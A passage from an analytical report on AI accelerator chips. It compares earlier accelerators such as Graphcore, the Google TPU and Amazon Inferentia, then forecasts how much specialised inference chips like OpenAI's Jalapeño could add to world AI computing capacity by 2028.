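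Graphcore, a British company founded in 2016, raised about $700 million, and investors valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020. It reported revenue of $2.7 million and a loss of $205 million for 2022. At the earlier illustrative price of $30,000 to replace one GPU, that revenue would correspond to replacing 90 GPUs. SoftBank bought the company in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, less than investors had put in.

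Graphcore's chips relied on SRAM, like Groq's. The second generation, from 2020, had 0.9 GB per chip, so a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight would fill about 78 chips. The chips also had little performance lead to offset their small memory. In an image-recognition training test in late 2021, a system with 16 of them took about as long as one with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs.

The American company Wave Computing raised about $200 million for a chip aimed mainly at training. In 2018 it bought MIPS, an established processor designer, and in April 2020 it filed for bankruptcy. The company that emerged in 2021 took the name MIPS and gave up AI chips. No reliable figure for Wave's AI revenue is public.

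All three companies had to persuade AI developers to adapt their programs to an unfamiliar chip, while Nvidia released the V100 in 2017 and the A100 in 2020. Nervana did not solve this problem even with Intel's factories, sales staff and budget behind it for more than three years.

### The cases compared

The table also includes Microsoft's first Maia chip and T0, two less successful chips whose makers had their own workloads to run on them. Jouppi and colleagues describe T0, a 1990s chip that accelerated 25 workstations for speech recognition research. "Years to volume" runs from the start of the project, or of the company where the project's start date is unclear. A dash means there is no reliable public figure.

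| Chip | Gain over the general chip at launch | Maker owned the workload? | Years to volume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 8087 (1980) | Up to about 100 times, on floating-point arithmetic only | No | – | Part of the main processor from 1989 |
| T0 (1995) | 25 times a workstation | Yes | Never | 25 machines |
| Ageia PhysX (2006) | Small in actual games | No | Never | GPUs took over in 2008 |
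| Google TPU (2015) | 13–15 times a GPU's speed | Yes | About 1, to first deployment | About 800,000 a quarter in 2026 |
| Google VCU (by 2020) | 2.9–4.7 times a GPU's output per dollar | Yes | At most 5 | Took over YouTube's main uploads |
| NETINT's video chips | – | No | At most 6 | Second generation on sale |
| Amazon Inferentia (2019) | 1.4–1.7 times a GPU's output per dollar | Partly | About 2 from announcement | Trainium took over its role |
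| Nervana (2019) | – | No | Never | Intel stopped development in 2020 |
| Wave Computing | – | No | Never | Bankrupt in 2020 |
| Graphcore (2018) | About equal per system in one 2021 test | No | Never | Sold in 2024 |
| Microsoft's first Maia | – | Yes | Never | Little use in AI services |

Owning the workload seems to help most. Google could test its chips on its own programs, move work over whenever a chip was ready, and decide for itself how much software to rewrite. Scott Silver, who oversaw YouTube's infrastructure, told Cherney that a custom chip becomes an obvious choice for a company that spends tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year on transcoding.

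The earlier break-even formula supports him. A chip that does 4.7 times as much per dollar pays for itself once doing the task the old way would cost 1.27 times the fixed cost. That is less than half the spending needed to justify a chip that does 1.5 times as much per dollar.

The successful chips also required little extra work from other people. Google's developers already wrote their models in TensorFlow, the company's own programming framework, and could move them to the TPU with little rewriting. Video formats are fixed standards, which helps explain how NETINT could sell to many customers without controlling their workloads. By contrast, Ageia needed hundreds of game developers to design for its card, and Graphcore needed AI developers to move away from CUDA.

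These accelerators needed more than a large technical advantage to succeed. T0 was 25 times as fast as an ordinary workstation, but few people needed neural networks in 1995. Nvidia matched much of the first TPU's arithmetic advantage within two years, but the TPU survived because Google kept improving it, had enough work for it and did not have to pay Nvidia's profit margin.

Of these cases, Inferentia's gain is closest to Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell. A company with its own workload used Inferentia steadily, but the chip never came close to displacing GPUs.

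### How far to trust the pattern

The best-known modern cases, taken alone, seem to be strong evidence that owning a workload helps a chip reach volume. All three chips whose developers owned a workload for them (the TPU, the VCU and Inferentia) reached volume, while PhysX, Nervana, Graphcore and Wave did not. If ownership made no difference, the probability of a split this clean would be 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent.

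Adding T0, Maia and NETINT changes the result considerably. Three of five workload owners then succeeded, against one of five independent sellers. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 26 per cent of the time. The 8087 is in neither count because Intel also made the chip that absorbed it. There are good practical reasons to think that owning the workload helps, but 10 cases are too few to show how much.

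Even this longer list is selective. Researchers have built custom chips for neural networks since about 1990, and few people remember early ones such as CNAPS and Synapse-1. Most of the commercial accelerators in the Lincoln survey have no public sales record. Companies also choose what to publish. Google described the TPU and the VCU in detail after they succeeded, while Microsoft has had less reason to publish comparable measurements of its first Maia. The true success rate is therefore probably lower than the table suggests, both for companies that build chips for their own use and for those that sell them.

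The growth of the market, however, favours today's start-ups. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its 2021 financial year, when Graphcore was launching its second chip, was $6.7 billion. By the last quarter of 2025, spending on AI chips was running at about 36 times that rate. One per cent of the market has therefore grown from $67 million a year, far too little to recover a fixed cost of $500 million, to $2.4 billion. A start-up today can therefore recover the cost of its chip with a market share that would have been too small for Graphcore.

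More companies also now have workloads large enough to justify custom accelerators. In 2015 Google was unusual in needing whole data centres for neural networks. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that Broadcom, which makes custom accelerators for several such companies, had $16.7 billion in revenue from AI chips and networking in one quarter, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

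Nvidia benefits from the same growth, because higher sales pay for faster improvement and for factory capacity reserved years ahead. The larger market makes it much easier for a specialised chip to survive than it was in 2020, but gives less reason to expect such chips to take a large share from GPUs.

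## Combining the parts into a forecast

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast the supply of AI computing would grow. Their errors help show which parts of a forecast for specialised chips need the widest uncertainty ranges.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted how the world's stock of AI chips would grow. It was written for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. The forecast assumed that each year chips would do 1.35 times as much computing for their size and factories would make 1.65 times as much chip area. Multiplying these rates, it predicted that the stock would grow about 2.25-fold a year. All figures in the table are in H100-equivalents.

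| | Dean's forecast | Estimates from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| Added in 2025 | 11 million | about 13 million |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million sold, 16 million running |
| Added in 2026 | 25 million | about 33 million |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million sold |

The estimates for the end of 2024 differ mostly because they cover different sales periods. Dean allowed 2 million H100-equivalents for chips sold before 2023, while Epoch AI's data start in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other companies. Dean's main error was underestimating the growth of new supply. He expected 2.2 times as much new capacity in 2025 as in 2024, while Epoch AI estimates 2.7 times. His forecast for the end of 2026 looks good for one made 20 months ahead. It looks about a quarter too low, which at recent growth rates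 is an error of three to four months.

Dean did worse on electricity. He expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts in 2025, but by Epoch AI's figures, the chips sold by late that year would draw about 20, including their servers and cooling. He also thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028, but wafers ran short in 2026. He named packaging and HBM as the limits instead, which was right for 2024 and 2025.

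The most relevant prediction is that a leading AI company would have its own inference chip in 2027, around when its revenue passed $50 billion a year. OpenAI fits this closely. Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026) reports that Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's Jalapeño chip between May and July 2026, and OpenAI expects large volumes in 2027.

Jalapeño is much smaller than the chip Dean imagined, which had the silicon area of 60 H100s and read 720 TB from memory each second. In Dean's scenario, the leading company would use the equivalent of 10,000 of those larger chips to run AI researchers by the end of 2027. Matching their combined memory bandwidth would take about 470,000 Jalapeños and nearly 600 megawatts. OpenAI has planned or discussed 400 megawatts so far.

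Dean expected even such a powerful chip to have only a small effect on world supply. He raised his estimate of the average performance of chips made in 2027, relative to their size, from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, mainly because of specialised inference chips. That adds 9 per cent, or about 5 million of the 60 million H100-equivalents he expected that year.

A forecast in dollars missed by much more. UKTIN's *Omdia* reports that the research firm Omdia expected yearly sales of AI chips for data centres to grow from $78 billion to $151 billion by 2029, with growth slowing sharply after 2026. Nvidia alone took in $111 billion from AI computing products between February and October 2025, according to Epoch AI, and by the end of that year sales across the whole market had reached an annual rate of about $240 billion. Omdia may have used a narrower definition, since Nvidia's revenue includes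 more than processors alone. But even if a third of the spending fell outside that definition, the remaining $160 billion would exceed the 2029 forecast.

Forecasts of the custom accelerators' share are harder to score. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that shipments of custom accelerators will grow by 44.6 per cent in 2026. Toyo Keizai reports that Broadcom shipped more than 3.5 times as many in May to July as a year earlier. Broadcom is only one supplier, though a very large one, and the forecast may be for servers, whereas Broadcom's figure is for chips. Even so, the forecast is probably much too low.

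In May 2026 Epoch AI suggested that the world's stock of AI computing capacity would roughly triple that year, as it had in 2025, partly because the largest cloud companies were raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. The current trend implies growth of about 2.65 times. Epoch AI later estimated that performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year. Combined with the growth in spending, this implies that new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49), the same rate as in the sales data.

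### Ways to forecast adoption

A forecaster can add up the gigawatts that companies have announced and reduce the total to allow for delays. If planned capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year, a delay of *d* years leaves only a fraction *g*^(−*d*) of it running on any given date. Suppose OpenAI has 400 megawatts of its own chips at the end of 2027 and aims for 10 gigawatts two years later. That is fivefold growth a year, which would give 2 gigawatts at the end of 2028. A six-month delay would reduce that to 0.9 gigawatts, and a one-year delay to 0.4.

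The main difficulty is choosing how long a delay to assume. Cerebras's is the only specialised chip with a public record of both promised and delivered capacity, and OpenAI was probably paying for less than a quarter of the 250 megawatts reportedly due in 2026. Adding up company statements could also count the same capacity more than once, as Google, Broadcom and Anthropic have all announced the same 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs. Verdict reports that the companies were still discussing that deployment with operating and financial partners.

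Another method fits an S-shaped curve to the new chips' share of the market. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

*s*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

In this formula, *s* is the share at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* sets the speed of growth, *t*₀ is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Early data give almost no information about the ceiling. The table shows two curves that both start at 1 per cent in 2026 and reach 2 per cent in 2027.

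| Year | Share with a ceiling of 10% | Share with a ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2027 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2028 | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 2030 | 7% | 13% |
| 2032 | 9% | 30% |

In 2028 the two curves differ by less than a tenth, which is smaller than the possible error in Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips, which could be off by a factor of 1.5. By 2032 one curve gives three times the share that the other does. The curve also cannot fall, so it would not have predicted Amazon's replacement of Inferentia with a more general chip.

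If a chip has only one user, the size of that user limits how much computing capacity the chip can add. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. If OpenAI kept that share and moved half of its computing to Jalapeño and its successors, these chips would level off at 5 to 7.5 per cent of the world total. OpenAI's share may well rise, since its computing power has been growing about fourfold a year.

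A forecaster can also start from how often earlier chips succeeded. In the cases compared above, three of five chips whose makers owned the workload reached volume, against one of five from independent sellers. If the forecaster begins with no view about the success rate, these results give 90 per cent ranges of 27 to 85 per cent for the first group and 6 to 58 per cent for the second. The ranges overlap heavily, and they leave out the uncertainty about whether chips from 1995 or 2015 are a fair comparison.

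Announced gigawatts are the best source for quantities up to 2028, because most chips that will be running by then are already in development. Forecasters can check the result against past cases. An S-curve will become useful only once several years of sales data are available.

### The gain when power is the limit

Suppose a fixed amount of new electrical power is available for inference. A share *p* of it goes to specialised chips, and the rest to GPUs. If a specialised chip produces *e* times as much output per watt as a GPU on sale at the same time, total output compared with using only GPUs is

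(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × *e* = 1 + *p*(*e* − 1)

Here *e* should include any difference in utilisation.

| Share of new inference power | *e* = 1.1 | *e* = 1.3 | *e* = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1% | +3% | +7% |
| 30% | +3% | +9% | +21% |
| 50% | +5% | +15% | +35% |

New capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, so a 7 per cent gain equals a little under one month of growth and a 35 per cent gain equals about four months. Epoch AI projected in May 2026 that inference capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the same gains equal about three weeks and about three months of growth, respectively.

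The value of 1.7 matches Jalapeño's result against Nvidia's GB300 on DeepSeek R1, but a lead over one generation of GPUs shrinks when the next one arrives. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of over 500 large AI systems, finds that their performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year. At that pace, a 1.7-times lead falls to 1.27 times after one year, and the chip is slightly behind after two. At the slower rate Dean used, 1.26, the lead would last 28 months.LPU-style gains of 1.7 for all chips installed in 2027 and 2028 would therefore require new designs that improve as fast as Nvidia's.

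The formula should not use Jalapeño's 104-fold lead at the GB300's highest speed, because with that figure a share of just 1 per cent would double the world's capacity.

### Three cases for the end of 2028

The share *p* depends on how much power new AI data centres get. Dylan Patel estimates that the United States is adding roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026. *The Epoch Brief* reports that 72 per cent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), so the world total would be about 28 gigawatts. If additions grow 1.8-fold a year, as the trends in capacity and efficiency imply, they come to 50 gigawatts in 2027 and 90 in 2028. Deloitte expected two-thirds of AI computing to go to inference in 2026. If the same share applied to the 140 gigawatts added in 2027 and 2028 combined, inference would get 93 gigawatts.

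The next table gives estimates of how much of that power will go to specialised inference chips by the end of 2028. The figures are in gigawatts and include power for cooling and other equipment.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own chips | 0.4 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Cerebras | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Meta's and Microsoft's own chips | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Other start-ups and Nvidia's LPU | 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
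| Total | 1.4 | 5.6 | 20.7 |

The low figure for OpenAI assumes that it runs a year late, and the middle figure assumes six months. The high figure assumes that it has 400 megawatts at the end of 2027 and then installs equal amounts in 2028 and 2029 to reach 10 gigawatts. For Cerebras, the middle figure is the capacity it has contracted for the end of 2027, arriving a year late, and the low figure is about half of that. The high figure is everything in its reported agreement with OpenAI, including options that run to 2030.

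Meta and Microsoft don't publish counts of their latest chips. Tom's Hardware gives a rated power of 750 watts for Microsoft's Maia 200 and 1,700 watts for Meta's MTIA 500, which Meta plans to deploy in large numbers in 2027. Doubling these figures to include the power used by the rest of the data centre, then taking a rough average, gives 2.5 kilowatts per chip. The three cases use 200,000, 1 million and 3 million chips. Three million is slightly less than a year of TPU shipments at the mid-2026 rate, so it would be a very fast expansion for both companies.

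The last row has the least evidence behind it. Its low figure corresponds to Etched's $1 billion of contracts. The middle and high figures are guesses that assume Nvidia sells its LPU alongside a modest share of its Rubin GPUs. Nvidia could exceed them if customers want faster answers, because it already has the factory capacity and the buyers. The table omits Anthropic's own chip because it is unlikely to reach volume production before 2030.

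Google's TPU 8i is also not added separately, because the growth trend already includes TPUs, though they could become a much larger part of it. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) describes output in the same range as Nvidia's. If that means 15 million a year, it is nearly five times the mid-2026 rate. Google would then keep its share of a market growing 2.5-fold a year if each chip were about a third more powerful by 2028.

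If the 2.5-fold trend continues, companies will add about 82 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 206 million in 2028. Two-thirds of the two-year total, about 193 million, would be for inference. The next table applies the formula to that amount.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new inference power, *p* | 1.5% | 6% | 22% |
| Output per watt compared with GPUs, *e* | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
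| Output of the specialised chips, H100-equivalents | 2.6 million | 15 million | 72 million |
| Net gain in H100-equivalents | −0.3 million | 3.5 million | 30 million |
| Net gain in new inference capacity | −0.2% | 1.8% | 15% |

The lowest value of *e* comes from the less favourable estimate of Jalapeño against Rubin. The middle value is the upper end of that estimate, because the direct comparison by Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño ahead. The highest value applies if specialised chips lead each new GPU by as much as they lead Blackwell.

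In the middle case, specialised chips produce as much as 15 million H100-equivalents, but only 3.5 million of that is new, because GPUs using the same power would have supplied the rest. A company announcement would give the larger figure. The net gain equals about one week of growth in AI computing capacity in the middle case and almost two months in the high case.

The middle share of 6 per cent is below the 10 to 30 per cent that dedicated chips won in Ethereum mining, which is reasonable because Jalapeño will have been in commercial use for about two years, compared with four for the mining chips. The high share of 22 per cent is about the same as the TPU's share of new computing capacity, which took Google 11 years to reach. The high case also requires every supplier to do well at the same time while Nvidia fails to close the gap, so it is better treated as an upper limit than as an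 outcome with a one-in-ten chance.

### The middle case if wafers are the limit

Wafers and HBM are more likely than power to limit world supply in 2027 and much of 2028. The calculation then depends on output per wafer:

output per wafer = output per watt × watts per wafer

The chip in the earlier example draws half as much power as a GPU with the same wafer area. With 1.3 times the GPU's output per watt, it produces only 0.65 times as much per wafer.

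In the middle case, making 5.6 gigawatts of such chips takes as many wafers as making 11.2 gigawatts of GPUs. The specialised chips do the work of only 7.3 gigawatts of GPUs, so using the wafers for them loses the output of 3.9 gigawatts of GPUs. That is 4.2 per cent of new inference capacity, or about 8 million H100-equivalents. In the high case, a gain of 15 per cent becomes a loss of nearly 7 per cent.

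The result would be similar if HBM were the limit, because Jalapeño draws about half as much power as Rubin per unit of HBM. A chip with 1.3 times a GPU's performance per watt would have to draw at least 77 per cent as much power per wafer to match the GPU's performance per wafer.

Dean estimated a gain of 9 per cent because he assumed that inference chips would do more computing for their size than GPUs. A design like his, which drops the training circuits and stacks memory directly on the processor, could do this, but none of the chips due by 2028 has yet demonstrated it in ordinary batched service. Chips such as d-Matrix's Corsair avoid the problem by using older production lines, but there is no sign that they will reach several gigawatts by 2028.

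Weighting a power limit and a wafer limit equally makes the middle case a loss of about 1 per cent, so the best single estimate of the net effect by the end of 2028 is close to zero. Companies may still have good reasons to install the chips, such as lower cost, faster answers or a shortage of power at their own sites.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input of the middle case at a time and leaves the others alone.

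| Input | Values tried | Net gain in new inference capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised chips installed | 1.4 to 20.7 GW | 0.5% to 6.6% |
| Limit on supply | wafers or power | −4.2% or 1.8% |
| Output per watt compared with GPUs | 0.9 to 1.7 | −0.6% to 4.2% |
| New AI power in 2027 and 2028 | 240 to 56 GW | 1.0% to 4.5% |
| Share of power used for inference | 80% to 50% | 1.5% to 2.4% |

The number of chips installed has the widest range, mostly because nobody outside Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia knows how many they plan to make. But whether those chips help at all depends on whether the buyers are short of power or of chips, so a forecaster with time to research only one question should choose that one.

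In the middle case, the specialised chips do the work of an extra 1.7 gigawatts of GPUs (5.6 × 0.3), however much other power is added. If yearly power additions stay at 28 gigawatts instead of growing, the same 1.7 gigawatts is a larger percentage of a smaller total.

The overall growth rate affects the forecast far more than any of these inputs. Epoch AI warns that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep growing rapidly after 2026. If spending on chips stops growing but performance per dollar still improves by 49 per cent a year, new inference capacity in 2027 and 2028 would be about 82 million H100-equivalents instead of 193 million. The difference is more than 30 times the capacity that specialised chips add in the middle case.

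### Cheaper inference and the rise in demand

If specialised chips make inference cheaper, people will use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. The extra demand affects prices, electricity use and how long a shortage lasts. It should not reduce the capacity forecast, because it does not change how many tokens the chips can produce.

Demand already appears to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI finds that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, has been rising about tenfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold growth in inference capacity. By one estimate, providers were together processing about 5 billion input and output tokens a second. The figures are uncertain because a token from a small model counts the same as one from a large model that needs many times as much computing. But prices also suggest that demand is outpacing supply,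 since renting a GPU for an hour cost about 30 per cent more by May 2026 than at the start of the year.

If demand grows tenfold a year, it would absorb the middle case's 1.8 per cent gain in about three days and the high case's 15 per cent in about three weeks. Specialised chips would therefore do little to end a shortage. They would also be unlikely to reduce electricity use while customers are waiting for capacity, because an operator that saves power on one chip can use that power to run another. Google similarly used its video chips to produce more videos in a format that had been too expensive.

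No one has measured how much of the growth in demand comes from lower prices. Models have become cheaper and more capable at the same time, and a programmer who starts using a coding agent may be responding to either change. A forecaster can test different values of the price elasticity, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 1.5, prices have to fall by 9 per cent for customers to use the high case's extra 15 per cent, and their total spending rises by 5 per cent. If it is 0.5, prices have to fall by about a quarter, and spending drops by 13 per cent. Demand for AI is also growing for other reasons, which these figures leave out.

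Omdia's analyst Alexander Harrowell argued that smaller and more efficient models would hold back investment in infrastructure, according to UKTIN, although he expected them to let more organisations use AI. But spending on chips passed Omdia's forecast for 2029 several years early. Model efficiency was only one influence on that spending, so the episode does not prove that the rebound was large, but it does make it risky to subtract future efficiency gains from the demand for chips.

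Specialised chips could eventually add to supply indirectly if higher spending on inference pays for more factories and power stations, but this would take years. TSMC's new 3-nanometre factories will ease supply constraints mainly in 2028, and any plant that companies order because of cheaper inference in 2027 would open after the forecast period.
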